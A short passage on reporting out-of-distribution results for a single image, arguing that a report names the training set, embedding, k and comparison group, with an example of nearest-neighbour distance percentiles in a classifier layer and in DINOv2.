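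A report on a single picture is more useful if it gives the training set, the embedding, k and the comparison group than if it only says the picture is "out of distribution". For example, it could say, "In the classifier's penultimate layer, the distance from this picture to its 10th nearest neighbour among 48,000 deduplicated training pictures is longer than for 98% of held-out pictures. The result is similar at k = 100, but in DINOv2's embedding the distance is ordinary."
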